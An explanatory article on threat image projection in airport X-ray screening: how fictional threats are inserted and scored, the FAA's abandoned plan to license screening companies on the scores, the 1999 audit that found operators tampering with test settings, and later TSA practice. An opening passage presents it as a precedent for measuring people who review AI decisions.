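# Threat image projection in airport baggage screening as a precedent for measuring human oversight

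## How threat image projection works

Threat image projection (TIP) is software in airport X-ray machines that adds fictional guns, knives and bombs to the images of real passengers' bags during ordinary work. It records how screeners respond. Screeners are the security officers who look at the X-ray image of each bag and decide whether it needs a search. The US aviation regulator was preparing to bring TIP to airport checkpoints in mid-2000, and authorities in the United States and Europe have since used it to score screeners.

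Threat image projection is relevant outside airports because other jobs also consist of watching for something that almost never comes. A fairly new one is checking the decisions of an AI system, with the power to overrule them. The reviewer may approve thousands of sound decisions before a dangerous one arrives, and the employer has little evidence beforehand of whether the reviewer would catch it. Airports have worked on the same problem for more than two decades.

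### Why a screener's ordinary record is not enough

Many airports use TIP because real threats are so rare, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022). In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed four years of results from a European airport where the average screener saw 345 fictional threats in half a year, in 2.9 per cent of bags. That is about 12,000 bags per screener, and in a normal half-year none of them contains a bomb, so real bombs alone would give no record of how well a screener detects them.

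Suppose that one screener would notice 95 bombs out of 100 and another only 40. After six months, neither has found a bomb, and neither is known to have missed one. The checkpoint would have no record of a missed bomb, because nobody opens a bag that the screener has cleared. Many of the bags that screeners do stop contain bottles over the 100 ml limit or electronics that the passenger forgot to take out, and spotting a water bottle is weak evidence that a screener would spot a bomb inside a portable radio.

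Fobes and Neiderman's patent *Threat image projection system*, filed in 1998 and granted in 2005, proposes testing screeners by adding an image of a threat to the X-ray image of a bag. Airports can also send someone through with a dummy bomb, but the patent describes problems with relying on this. Staff come to recognise the person and look harder whenever that person appears, so the airport has to keep finding new people, and measuring each screener's performance raises the cost further.

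The principle is older than airport screening. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent noted in 1964 that people had often proposed mixing artificial signals with real ones for people monitoring radar and for industrial inspectors, who also sit through long stretches when nothing happens. Those proposals were meant to make the watchers more efficient, but a computer that inserts the signals can also record who notices them.

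### One test image from start to finish

In the process the patent describes, the screener first logs in with an identification number and a passcode. The screener's name then appears on the monitor, where a supervisor can check that it matches the person at the screen. Without the login, the score could be linked only to a machine, not to a particular screener. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners rotated between four positions about every 20 minutes and logged in each time they reached the X-ray screen.

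The software counts each bag on the belt and checks whether a test is due. Three settings control the schedule: a ratio of tests to bags, a range, and a degree of randomness. All three are based on the number of bags, not on time, so there are few tests in a quiet hour. In Fobes and Neiderman's design, only users with the highest of four access levels could change the settings. That level was given to security managers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then regulated US airport security.

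When a test is due, the software draws a threat from the image library, the stored set of fictional threats. The same managers decide the mix, which in one example in the patent is 30 per cent bombs, 20 per cent guns, 10 per cent knives, 10 per cent hazardous materials and 30 per cent ready-made images of whole bags. The software then checks that the item fits inside the bag, because a large weapon inside the outline of a small purse would be an obvious fake. If the item does not fit, the software cancels the test and displays a message telling the screener so, because part of the item may already have flashed onto the screen.

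If the item fits, the software merges it into the image of the bag. The screener then has a few seconds (six in the patent's example) to press a "threat" button. If the screener presses it in time, the software displays a message that the threat was fictional and the screener found it, and stores a hit. If the screener doesn't press it in time, the software reports a missed test and stores a miss.

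The screener may also press the button when the software has added nothing to the image of a bag. The message then says that there was no fictional threat. Staff still have to find out what is in the bag, so they search it by hand or swab it for traces of explosives.

After a test, the fictional item disappears and the bag needs another look, because it belongs to a real passenger and could also hold a real weapon. At the airport in Buser and colleagues' study, the screener had to inspect the same image again without the fictional item. A screener who has just found that item may be tempted to clear the bag without checking for anything else.

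Finally, the system stores the result in a database under the screener's name. In the 1998 design, supervisors and managers could call up reports by month or by screener, but screeners could not. The machine could hold three months of results. After 30 days without a download, a reminder appeared on the monitor. An urgent reminder followed after 60 days, and after 90 days the machine stopped scanning bags until someone downloaded the data. Airports and authorities now often combine the results over six-month periods.

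### Two kinds of test image

The test just described uses a fictional threat image (FTI), an X-ray picture of a threat item alone, which the software merges into the image of a real passenger's bag. The other kind of test image is the combined threat image (CTI), a ready-made X-ray picture of a whole bag with a threat inside, which the software shows between the images of real bags.

The kind of image an airport can use depends on where the screener sits. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) described FTIs as the method for cabin baggage and CTIs as the method for hold baggage. Screeners at a passenger checkpoint can see the passengers and their luggage, so they would notice if a CTI showed a bag that nobody had put on the belt. Hold baggage screeners usually work out of sight of the passengers, so an invented bag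 can pass as real. The division is less firm than it was in 2005. The publication list of CASRA, a Zurich research centre for security screening, includes a 2024 comparison of local and remote cabin baggage screening, and the objection to CTIs largely disappears when the screener works away from the checkpoint.

CTIs are better for testing screeners. Experts can review each one beforehand and discard those that look wrong or are far too easy. The threat is always in the same bag at the same spot, so two screeners who get the same CTI face the same task. A CTI can also be paired with an image of the same bag without the threat. For the hold baggage library in Hofer and Schwaninger's study, police experts chose 64 improvised bombs, and each bomb went into 8 bags of graded difficulty. Every bag also appeared without its bomb, which gave a library of just over a thousand images, half of them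 harmless. If a screener reports a bomb in one of the harmless images, it is certainly a false alarm.

An FTI leaves much more to chance, because the software places the item at a random position in whatever bag is on the belt. The same knife may land in an empty corner of a sports bag for one screener and behind a laptop and cables for the next, and both results count equally. Merging can also leave visible flaws in the image. *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found such flaws in about one in six images. The advantage of an FTI is that the bag is real and belongs to a passenger standing a few metres away, so nothing about the luggage itself reveals the test.

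### Hits, misses and the score

Any decision about a bag has one of four outcomes, depending on what is in the image and what the screener does.

| | Screener reports a threat | Screener clears the bag |
|---|---|---|
| Threat in the image | Hit | Miss |
| No threat in the image | False alarm | Correct clearance |

The usual TIP score is the hit rate, the share of test images containing a threat that the screener reports:

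hit rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

A screener who is shown 40 fictional threats and reports 34 of them has a hit rate of 34 ÷ 40, or 85 per cent. With so few tests, luck has a large effect on the rate. If three of the six missed knives had appeared in emptier bags, the same screener might have scored 37 out of 40, or 92.5 per cent.

The bottom row of the table has a rate of its own:

false alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct clearances)

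Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger point out in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (2019) that the hit rate and the false alarm rate should be considered together. A screener who becomes more willing to report threats will raise both rates, and one who reports every bag will have a hit rate of 100 per cent but be useless as a screener. The hit rate alone therefore reflects both how well screeners see threats and how readily they report them.

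Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence, offers ways to pull them apart. Its best-known measure is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Take two screeners who both have a hit rate of 85 per cent. If the first raises false alarms on 3 per cent of harmless bags, d′ is about 2.9. If the second does so on 12 per cent, d′ is about 2.2, and the second screener is the weaker one despite the equal score. The correction is itself imperfect. When 31 screeners in an experiment by Sterchi and colleagues followed an instruction to report threats more readily, their d′ fell, although a good measure of ability should have stayed put. They recommend calculating a second measure alongside it, one that gives the false alarm term half the weight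 of the hit term before rescaling.

This matters little in practice for cabin baggage, because FTI systems do not yield a proper false alarm rate. The patent provided for storing all four outcomes, but the cabin reports that Hofer and Schwaninger used left out correct clearances and counted together every button press on a bag without a test image. A real gun found by a screener would have been recorded in the same column as a mistake. Even so, the rate of such alarms varied worryingly across 333 cabin screeners, from 0 to 19 per cent, and it seems unlikely that they all meant the same thing by "threat".

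How fast the scores build up depends on the insertion rate, the share of screened bags on which TIP shows a test image. Buser and colleagues give 1 to 4 per cent as the usual range for FTIs. At those rates, a screener who checks 12,000 bags in half a year gets 120 to 480 tests. Hofer and Schwaninger used one test image for every 50 bags in their cabin baggage study and one for every 30 in their hold baggage study. A higher rate gives a more reliable score sooner, but each test takes up the screener's time and holds up the queue. A higher rate also raises the share of bags that seem to contain a threat further above the real share, which is close to zero.

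### Covert tests and classroom tests

TIP is easy to confuse with the two other common ways to test screeners. One is the covert test, in which an instructed person tries to carry a real or dummy prohibited item through security. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening in the United States, described its procedure in *Covert Testing*. Its agents warn the local police on the morning of the test, for safety, but the TSA's own managers at the airport learn of it only after it has begun. Afterwards the agents reveal themselves and go through the results with the officers.

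A covert test covers the whole checkpoint, including the hand search and the pat-down, whereas TIP ends when the screener presses the button. A covert test also uses a physical object that goes through the X-ray machine. But the airport in Buser and colleagues' study produced about 1.2 million TIP results in four years, compared with roughly 1,200 usable covert tests of cabin baggage. That is about two and a half for each screener tested, too few to grade an individual. Buser and colleagues still advise airports against replacing covert tests with TIP, partly because screeners who only ever see fictional threats may come to treat the message that no test image is present as a message that the bag is safe.

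The third way is a classroom test, in which screeners sit at a computer away from the checkpoint and judge a fixed set of X-ray images. Schwaninger, Hardmeier and Hofer (2005), in *Aviation Security Screeners Visual Abilities & Visual Knowledge Measurement*, used one such test, the prohibited items test, to find out whether screeners had learned what forbidden objects look like in X-rays. Sterchi and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 128 images, 64 of which contained a threat. Everyone judges the same images, and the examiner knows which ones are harmless, so the examiner can calculate both rates in the table above directly.

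But half the bags in that experiment held a weapon, and the participants knew they were in an experiment. *Threat image projection in CCTV* (Neil, Thomas and Baker, 2007) criticised the British Home Office's own earlier studies of security camera operators because subjects who know about a test probably concentrate harder than they would on a normal shift. It proposed using TIP to superimpose threats on the live camera feed at random moments. A classroom test is evidence of what a screener can do, while TIP comes closer to measuring what the screener does on a normal shift. Screeners still know that TIP is running, but they don't know when a threat image will appear.

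### Three purposes in one system

TIP's fictional threats have always been meant to serve other purposes besides measurement. When the FAA was introducing TIP, officials hoped that showing these images throughout the shift and recording the responses would make screeners more diligent, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). The TSA later used TIP both to train and to test screeners on the job, as ASIS International's *Spotting IEDs Amid the iPods* (2007) reported. QinetiQ, which has supported the British programme for over 20 years, lists measurement alongside familiarity with threat items, motivation and vigilance in *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

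These aims conflict in practice. Learners need immediate feedback, which TIP provides, but feedback makes an image less useful for later tests because the screener may remember it. Images do recur. At the airport studied by Buser and colleagues, a screener took about 700 tests a year, drawn from two libraries that each showed about 250 items from four angles, with at least a tenth of the images replaced annually. Some of any improvement may therefore come from remembering the library, which would help little in detecting a bomb that is not in it.

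Training and testing also call for different images. Training should show each screener more of the threats that screener keeps missing, while a fair test should show everyone the same images. The TIP software of the mid-2000s chose threats purely at random, which did not suit either purpose especially well.

Vigilance also complicates the score. If a fictional threat every 30 or 50 bags keeps screeners alert, the hit rate describes their performance in that alert state and would be a poor guide to how they perform on a machine with TIP switched off. It is also a fair guide to how well they detect real threats only if the alertness extends to those threats. Screeners could instead be alert to flaws left by the projection, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) made it a condition of TIP's effectiveness that screeners cannot find the fictional item just by looking for such flaws.

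Easy images may be enough to keep screeners attentive, but they cannot be used to distinguish strong screeners from average ones. Hofer and Schwaninger encountered this problem with their 333 cabin screeners, who had spent several weeks getting used to the standard image library before individual scoring began. By then, most of them appeared to be finding nearly everything in it, and their hit rates were so similar that seven months of data were not enough to rank them reliably.

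## The FAA's plan to license screening companies on their scores, 1996–2002

From 1996 to 2001 the FAA worked on a rule that would have let it revoke a screening company's licence if the company's employees scored too low on TIP. The rule never took effect. While the FAA was preparing it, government auditors visited twelve US airports and found that people at five of them had been accessing the TIP settings without permission.

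### Who did the screening

In the 1990s, airlines were responsible for screening passengers in the United States, and most hired security firms to do it. By mid-2000, almost 100 firms employed an estimated 18,000 screeners, who checked over two million people a day, according to *Aviation Security* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. No regulations dealt specifically with these firms, as lawmakers heard at a U.S. House hearing that year.

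The FAA supervised the airlines instead, partly through covert tests with guns and other standard test objects. It could fine an airline up to $11,000 for each object a screener missed. Its agents also carried dummy bombs that were harder to spot, but the FAA treated those tests as training and fined nobody for misses. Screeners missed 13 per cent of the standard test objects in 1978 and about 20 per cent in 1987. From 1997 the FAA kept the results secret, though it admitted they were unsatisfactory. Some real misses came to light by luck, when screeners found a loaded gun on a connecting passenger who had already cleared a checkpoint at another airport.

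GAO put much of the blame on turnover. Turnover averaged 126 per cent across 19 large airports in the year to April 1999, and reached 416 per cent in St Louis. One airport trained 993 screeners in about a year and had 142 left at the end of it. Many firms at the largest airports paid new screeners $6 an hour or less. At one airport, a screener could start on $6.25 an hour while a fast-food restaurant in the same building offered $7. When a screener missed a gun, the FAA fined the airline, so it had no direct power over the firm that had hired and trained the screener.

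### The 1996 mandate and the 1998 withdrawal

On 17 July 1996 a TWA airliner crashed shortly after leaving New York. Investigators later ruled out terrorism, but the crash had already prompted President Clinton to set up the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security. On 9 September the commission made 20 recommendations, one of which was to develop uniform performance standards for selecting, training and certifying screening companies and their employees. A month later Congress passed the Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act. Section 302 ordered the FAA to certify the companies, in effect to license them, and to develop the standards.

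The FAA began in March 1997 with an advance notice, which a US agency uses to ask for comments before drafting a rule. The notice raised ten issues, including how to measure screeners' performance and encourage a stronger sense of professionalism. Most of the twenty comments supported national standards, but about a third of the commenters thought certifying individual screeners would improve safety more than certifying their employers. Two airport associations argued that certified screeners would have a skill other employers valued, and would be paid accordingly. The FAA still planned to certify companies because it had no legal authority to certify individuals, as GAO's *Aviation Security* (1999) explained.

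In May 1998 the FAA withdrew the notice. Its *Certification of Screening Companies* (1998) described "having a reliable and consistent way to measure the screeners' performance" as a critical step in certifying companies, and the FAA did not yet have one. TIP was supposed to provide that measure. The FAA was testing it at airports and expected validation to take another six to eight months, after which work on the rule could resume.

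Congress ordered a licence based on performance before anyone could measure that performance, and the FAA delayed the licence until it had a measure. The delay was defensible because a standard based on the existing covert tests would have rested on a few attempts per checkpoint. But it also made the rule depend on TIP, so every later problem with TIP affected the rule too.

### How a score was to hold a company to account

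The FAA planned to use TIP results to set a performance standard, which it would write into the security programme that each company had to follow. It would then compare each company's results with the standard. A company that fell short could lose the certificate it needed to do screening. Airlines would continue to oversee the companies they hired, but the companies would also answer directly to the FAA.

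The FAA hoped this would raise pay. A company that needed good scores to stay in business would have a reason to train its screeners better and pay them enough to keep them. Most of the airline, airport and screening company representatives GAO interviewed thought certification could improve performance. The FAA also wanted to break the TIP results down by screener, airport, airline and type of threat to find weak spots, and to check whether people who did well in new recruitment tests later did well at the X-ray screen.

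Company scores were statistically more reliable than individual scores because they pooled many screeners' results. A screener whose true hit rate is 85 per cent and who sees 40 fictional threats will typically score within about 6 percentage points of that figure, which is too imprecise for a fair ranking. A company with 100 such screeners collects 4,000 results, which reduces the typical error to about half a point. With turnover at 126 per cent a year, many screeners would also have left before they had a meaningful individual score.

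However, pooling results only removes luck. If one company's machines show easier images, or show them at moments the staff can predict, its average will be too high no matter how many results are pooled. Companies can therefore be compared fairly only if every machine runs the same test in the same way.

### The validation of January 1999

In February 1999 FAA officials told GAO that they had analysed the TIP data the month before and had validated the system as an effective and reliable way to measure screeners' performance. They had expected to finish in September 1998, but one manufacturer had been slow to get its equipment working, and the software had not provided enough identification numbers for every screener to have a separate one. Screeners could not be scored individually without separate numbers. The FAA said it had fixed the shortage of numbers.

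In October of the same year, the Transportation Department's inspector general advised the FAA not to rely on any TIP data for the time being. This advice and GAO's statement probably concerned different machines, which would explain why they appear to contradict each other. GAO described TIP as an addition to the X-ray machines at passenger checkpoints, and the FAA's test plan of August 1996 was for checkpoint operations. The inspector general's auditors looked only at the CTX 5500, an explosives detection system (EDS) for checked baggage that raises its own alarm when it detects possible explosives. The checkpoint machines used fictional threat images, while the CTX used combined threat images of whole bags.

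That explanation does not fully justify the January statement. GAO reported the FAA's conclusion without supporting figures and noted that TIP was still in research and development. The FAA's human factors researchers were still studying how experience, training and shift length affected the results, and did not expect to finish until mid-1999. In March 2000, more than a year after the validation, Alexis Stefani, the department's assistant inspector general for auditing, told a House subcommittee that TIP was less developed on checkpoint machines, where the FAA was still evaluating it, than on the CTX. In *Aviation Security*, Stefani (2000) urged the FAA to complete a successful field evaluation before buying the machines in bulk.

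A validation study done while researchers look after the equipment can show that the scores separate good screeners from poor ones, but not that they will still do so once the people being scored control the equipment.

### What the auditors found

The auditors worked at seven airports from April to June 1999: Honolulu, Los Angeles, Portland, San Francisco, Seattle-Tacoma and the two serving Washington. They interviewed airline and screening-company staff, FAA agents and the manufacturer's engineers, watched operators respond to test images, and checked the machines' settings. In July and August they also visited Miami, Chicago O'Hare and the three main New York airports. *Report on the Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment* (Stefani, 1999) presented the results on 21 October.

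The FAA had told the airlines to "turn TIP on" without further direction. They knew about the system only from the field engineers of InVision Technologies, which made the CTX, and from a short section in the operator's guide. Some airlines and screening companies ran TIP as they saw fit, and others ignored it while they waited for instructions.

There was no fixed insertion rate either, so an InVision engineer or a manager at the screening company chose the rate. The FAA said that one test image per 100 bags, plus or minus 25, was typical, but the auditors found much higher rates at three airports. One busy machine showed a test image every eight bags, plus or minus two. A manager at a screening company could therefore set the difficulty of a test that the FAA meant to use to judge that company.

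The most serious finding was that CTX operators at two airports had learned passwords meant only for supervisors and managers, and had used them to switch TIP off or change how often it showed a test. In one case they raised the insertion rate from 1 in 50 bags to 1 in 3 and cut the random variation from plus or minus 100 bags to zero. Representatives of an airline and of the screening company involved believed that the manufacturer's technicians had been giving out the high-level password.

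The auditors reported this to the FAA's security manager at the airport, who was supposed to have the password changed. When they came back, the old password still worked and somebody had disabled TIP on one machine, so they reported it again.

Stefani concluded that the programme had been compromised, and that any comparison of operators between airports would be statistically invalid until the FAA had found the affected results and allowed for them. The twelve airports were a small, non-random sample, and the auditors did not estimate how many scores were false. TIP was also new on these machines, so some of the disorder may have been ordinary early problems. But the auditors were not trying to measure a typical error rate, and once operators at two airports had the passwords, the FAA could no longer assume that scores from other airports were genuine.

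### How the change made the tests predictable

At the original setting, the software scheduled a test image after 50 bags, then shifted it by a random number of up to 100 bags in either direction. The audit does not explain what happened when the result was below zero, but presumably the test came at once. Four gaps in a row might have been 12, 131, 0 and 87 bags, so an operator who had just seen a test could not tell when the next would come.

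After the change, the screen showed this:

bag, bag, bag, **test**, bag, bag, bag, **test**, bag, bag, bag, **test**

If every fourth image is a test, an operator who has seen one test can get a hit rate of 100 per cent by reporting a threat on every fourth image after it, without looking at any of them. The operator also knows that the three images in between, which show real bags that will be loaded onto an aircraft, are not tests.

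The same reasoning applies to the audit's other settings. The table assumes that the random variation is in the gap between one test and the next.

| Setting | Bags between one test and the next | Possible gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50, plus or minus 100 | 0 to 150 | 151 |
| 1 in 100, plus or minus 25 | 75 to 125 | 51 |
| 1 in 8, plus or minus 2 | 6 to 10 | 5 |
| 1 in 3, no variation | 3 | 1 |

On the machine set to 1 in 8, an operator who had worked out the pattern could rule out a test for the six bags after each one. If all five possible gaps were equally likely, the seventh bag would have a 1 in 5 chance of being a test. If no test appeared, the chance would rise to 1 in 4 for the next bag, then 1 in 3, then 1 in 2, and after ten bags without a test the next image would be certain to be one.

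Even the setting that the FAA called typical had this weakness. At 1 in 100, plus or minus 25, no test can appear during the 75 bags after the previous test, so an operator who knew the setting could relax for more than half of the shift. The setting that the operators overrode was the least predictable of the four. If every image had the same independent chance of being a test, whether 1 in 100 or 1 in 8, operators could not predict the next test by counting bags.

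A high insertion rate also makes the predictable tests a larger share of the total. Suppose an operator can really find 60 per cent of bombs. Over 5,000 bags, with a test in 1 bag out of 50, the operator gets 100 tests and scores 60 hits. Somebody then changes the setting so that a test appears in exactly every third bag. The machine scans 225 bags a day, so it gets through another 600 in less than three days. Those bags contain 200 tests, and the operator finds all of them by counting. The operator's total is now 260 hits out of 300, or 87 per cent.

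Anyone who compared the number of tests with the number of bags would notice that 200 tests in 600 bags was odd. Smaller changes would be harder to spot. If the operators had kept the rate at 1 in 50 and removed only the random variation, the number of tests would have looked normal, but every test would still have been predictable.

It is unclear why the operators tampered with TIP. They may have wanted better scores, but some turned TIP off, which improves nobody's score. Boredom or irritation would explain that just as well. They had little to gain at the time, because the licensing rule did not exist and no company could lose its certificate. The FAA was proposing to add a strong reason to cheat to a system that operators were already tampering with.

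### The FAA's assurance and the return visit

On 17 August 1999, the inspector general's office sent the FAA a draft of its report. The FAA replied on 14 September that its own field agents could reset the rates, and that airline and screening company staff could not reach the settings with their assigned password levels. The CTX had four password levels, like the design in Fobes and Neiderman's patent.

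The FAA's assurance may well have described the design correctly, but people had obtained passwords above their level. By then the auditors had found airline or screening company staff with unauthorised access to the settings at three of the first seven airports they visited and at two of the five they visited later. On 16 September, two days after the assurance, they returned to one of the original seven and found that an airline employee could change the insertion rate on a CTX 5500 and had already done so.

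Stefani recommended that the FAA issue procedures for using TIP, put standard controls on access to it, and not rely on any of the data until both had been working long enough. The FAA agreed with all three recommendations but was slow to act. It called the auditors' first deadline of 17 September unattainable and promised guidance for its field agents by 1 October. On 7 October it expected to issue the guidance within a few days, but a week later it still had not done so. It did decide to hold back further threat images until it was convinced that InVision had changed all the passwords, revised its maintenance procedures and modified the software to protect the passwords better.

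The guidance, sent to the airlines in November 1999, standardised how often test images appeared, tightened control over the passwords, and required TIP to be on in every screening session. Stefani told Congress in March 2000 that this should produce more consistent data from the CTX, but cited no new inspection to show that it had. The earlier password change had also existed on paper but was never made, and the auditors found this out only because they went back to check.

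### The proposal of January 2000

The FAA issued its proposed rule on 15 December 1999, about a month after the guidance, and published it on 5 January 2000. Every company that screened passengers or baggage for an airline would need an FAA certificate, and airlines that did their own screening would have to meet the same standards. The rule would also require TIP on all X-ray and EDS equipment. The FAA said in the Federal Register (2000) that it wanted consistent high performance and more accountability from the companies, and planned to get them through performance measurements and new tests for screeners.

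Two airline associations asked for another 90 days to comment. They argued that the rule was long and complex, and that many small screening companies had never dealt with the FAA's procedures. According to the FAA's *Certification of Screening Companies* (2000), the agency gave them 30 days because Congress had ordered it to improve screening without delay. The agency held public meetings in Washington, San Francisco and Fort Worth and received 31 comments.

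The proposal also prohibited cheating on screener tests, and no commenters objected. The ban was aimed at copying and improper help on the computer-based exams that screeners took during training. A version of it became law in 2002, in a rule that also barred screening companies from supervising their own trainees' readiness test. The supervisor had to be an airline employee or a government official who was not a screener. The CTX had no such separation in 1999.

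### Delays, and a misleading measure of progress

When GAO reported on the plan in June 2000, it was years behind schedule. The FAA had meant to begin adding TIP to 284 existing X-ray machines at 19 large airports in April 1998, but gave up because of hardware and software problems and bought new machines with TIP already installed. In March 2000 it had 30 of them on trial at six airports and planned to buy another 1,380. The expected date of the final rule had moved from March 1999 to March 2000, then to the end of 2000, and then to May 2001. One senator complained at a U.S. Senate hearing that "five years is too long to wait".

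The machines would not reach every airport until the end of September 2003, but the FAA wanted to certify the first companies in 2002. It was therefore considering a standard based partly on TIP and partly on its covert tests. Companies at different airports might then have been judged on different kinds of evidence, and the FAA was already misreading the covert tests.

The FAA had a goal of improving the detection of dangerous objects in carry-on bags, and it reported that it had almost met this goal for 1999. But GAO found that detection had become worse, because screeners had found a smaller share of both the standard test objects and the dummy bombs than the year before. The FAA had combined the results for the two types, and the combined rate rose because agents had used more of the easy standard objects and fewer of the difficult bombs. The real rates are secret, but invented numbers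 show how this can happen.

| | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard objects found | 400 of 500 (80%) | 624 of 800 (78%) |
| Dummy bombs found | 200 of 500 (40%) | 76 of 200 (38%) |
| All objects found | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |

FAA officials said they left the choice of objects to the agents and had not considered the effect of a different mix. GAO recommended a separate goal for each type of test. The FAA refused because the Transportation Department was trying to limit the number of its goals.

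The FAA could get this result without cheating, and a TIP score can mislead in the same way. A company whose machines happened to show more guns and fewer bombs would look better than rivals whose screeners were equally able. A fair standard would have needed protected settings and either the same mix of threats on every machine or a separate pass mark for each type of threat.

GAO also compared the United States with Belgium, Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Most of them trained their screeners for longer and paid them better, and none reported turnover much above 50 per cent. In a joint test with one of these countries, the foreign screeners found more than twice as many objects as the Americans. GAO could not tell which differences mattered, and one joint test is weak evidence, but the comparison suggests that low American detection rates had causes that better measurement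 alone would not remove. The FAA argued that measurement would lead companies to raise pay, but nobody had the chance to test this.

### September 2001 and the end of the plan

The FAA approved the final rule for publication shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Later that month Route Fifty reported that the agency would put the rule into effect in the coming weeks, and an FAA spokeswoman confirmed that the agency would withdraw certification from companies whose screeners did not meet its standards. By then the FAA had 600 TIP systems in place and was spending $80 million on more than 1,400 new X-ray machines. It declined to say whether the airports the hijackers had departed from were using TIP.

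On 19 November 2001 Congress passed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act, which created the TSA and gave it a year to take over passenger and baggage screening from the airlines. Most screeners would become federal employees, leaving hardly any private companies to license. The rule the FAA had spent five years preparing lost its purpose, and no company ever gained or lost a certificate because of its TIP scores.

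Parts of the plan survived in February 2002, when the two agencies moved the FAA's security regulations to the TSA and added stricter training and testing for new screeners. FAA and TSA's *Civil Aviation Security Rules* (2002) also made TIP results and threat images sensitive security information, which the agencies may not release. This was sensible, because an attacker who knew the scores could choose the weakest checkpoint or the type of weapon that screeners most often missed, and one who had seen the image library would know which threats screeners had practised on. But the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the scores for the kind of tampering that auditors found in 1999, so the public has to rely on official auditors to find it and publish what they can.

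In November 2002 the TSA announced in the Federal Register (2002) that it would take no further action on the licensing proposal. The agency would govern its own screeners through internal policies. Private companies could still screen at some airports under a small pilot programme, and the TSA would hold them to their contracts.

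## The TSA's use of the scores since 2002

TIP was off when the TSA took over airport screening in November 2002. Officials had shut it down right after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because they feared screeners would mistake fictional threats for real ones, causing delays and panic, according to GAO's *Airport Passenger Screening* (2003). The TSA told GAO that it had not restarted TIP sooner because it had other priorities, no automatic way to collect the results, and too little training and money.

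By September 2003 the TSA had deployed more than 50,000 screeners, and covert tests were its only evidence of how well they detected threats. According to figures GAO published in 2005, the TSA had run 869 of these tests in about a year, fewer than one for every 50 screeners. It made the tests hard to pass in order to expose weaknesses, and regarded each result as a "snapshot" rather than a measure of anyone's performance.

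In October 2003 the TSA began restarting TIP, with 2,400 threat images in place of the FAA's 200 or so. By April 2004 it had restarted TIP on all but one of more than 1,800 checkpoint lanes, but only for carry-on baggage. The TSA had also planned to add TIP to checked baggage scanners, but it ran into technical problems and then, in December 2004, postponed the plan because of budget cuts. Checked baggage screeners were already the least tested group. Their annual recertification had no X-ray image test, and fewer than a fifth of the covert tests up to September 2004 involved checked bags.

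### Headquarters' caution and the airports' practice

The TSA planned to use the new results to find out which types of threat the screeners missed and what training they needed. It did not plan to judge individuals by them, because it did not believe TIP alone adequately reflected a screener's performance. But in April 2004 it gave its Federal Security Directors, the senior TSA officials at airports, a way to look up results by screener. In a GAO survey, directors responsible for more than 60 per cent of the airports covered said they used TIP data to evaluate individual screeners, or planned to.

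The TSA's caution was reasonable, but the agency had given managers a score for each screener and few other regular measures to compare it with.

The agency also considered an adaptive version of TIP, which would show screeners fewer of the threats they found easily and more of those they missed. That would have suited training better than testing, and screeners' scores might have fallen as they improved. In December 2004 officials said the idea depended on funding, and in 2017 the TSA still described image insertion as random.

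### Monthly checks against a secret target

GAO reported in 2016 that official policy required directors to check TIP results every month and send any screener who fell below a target percentage to remedial training. Many directors had already been doing this before it was required. The target is secret. The consequences of a low TIP score were milder than those of failing the annual proficiency review, in which a screener who failed the same component two or three times could lose the job.

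A monthly check reacts quickly, but it relies on few tests. The number of test images per screener is not public either, but if the target were 80 per cent and each screener got 40 images a month, a screener who finds 85 per cent of threats in the long run would still miss the target by chance in about one month out of seven. That screener would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of missing it at least once in a year. A screener who finds only 75 per cent would meet the target in about three months out of ten. Such errors do little harm if the only result is extra training, but they matter much more if a director also uses the monthly figure in a performance evaluation.

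Headquarters used the results to maintain the image library. Staff might replace an image that screeners nearly always found with a harder one, or check whether an image they often missed was unrealistically difficult. Replacing easy images keeps the test from becoming so easy that everyone passes, but it also makes the scores harder to compare over time. If screeners improve and the images become harder at the same pace, the national hit rate stays level. Adjusting the difficult images is also risky, since screeners may miss a bomb because it looks unrealistic or because they have a real weakness that a terrorist could exploit.

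### Airports that reported nothing

TSA policy required airport staff to download TIP results by hand from each X-ray machine and upload them to a national database every month. GAO examined the results for fiscal years 2009 to 2014 and found them too incomplete to describe national trends. In fiscal 2013, the worst year, nearly 14 per cent of airports reported nothing, which would be about 60 of the nearly 440 airports where the TSA was screening. By 2014 every airport in the two largest categories was reporting, but non-reporting had generally increased among the smallest airports.

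Some results were missing because screeners had not been tested. Between 2009 and 2012 the TSA installed new X-ray machines that had software problems with TIP, and it left TIP off on them for long periods. Other results never reached headquarters because older machines could not upload them automatically and nobody sent them by hand. Some airports had no commercial flights for part of the year or had lost them altogether, though the TSA could not say how many.

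An airport's director can still read TIP results and order training if the results are kept only at the airport. But no results exist when TIP is off, and screeners also lose whatever alertness the test images produce.

The TSA could not tell how much data was missing, because it did not regularly check which airports had reported, and the number of machines at each airport changed too often for it to easily tell a full report from a partial one. It was fitting new machines with automatic uploading but paused the work in 2015 over network security, after hackers had breached the federal government's personnel office. Machines kept scanning bags even when airports ignored the reporting rule, whereas in Fobes and Neiderman's design they would eventually have stopped.

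The gaps weaken a comparison GAO made in 2012. It used TIP results from fiscal years 2009 to 2011 to compare the 16 airports with private screeners against the averages for airports of similar size and for the whole country. The private screeners scored above the average for their size of airport about half the time. GAO warned that checkpoint layout, the type of traveller and other factors also affect performance, so it could not attribute the differences to who employed the screeners. It later found the national data unreliable for a period that includes those years, so the averages may also have been wrong.

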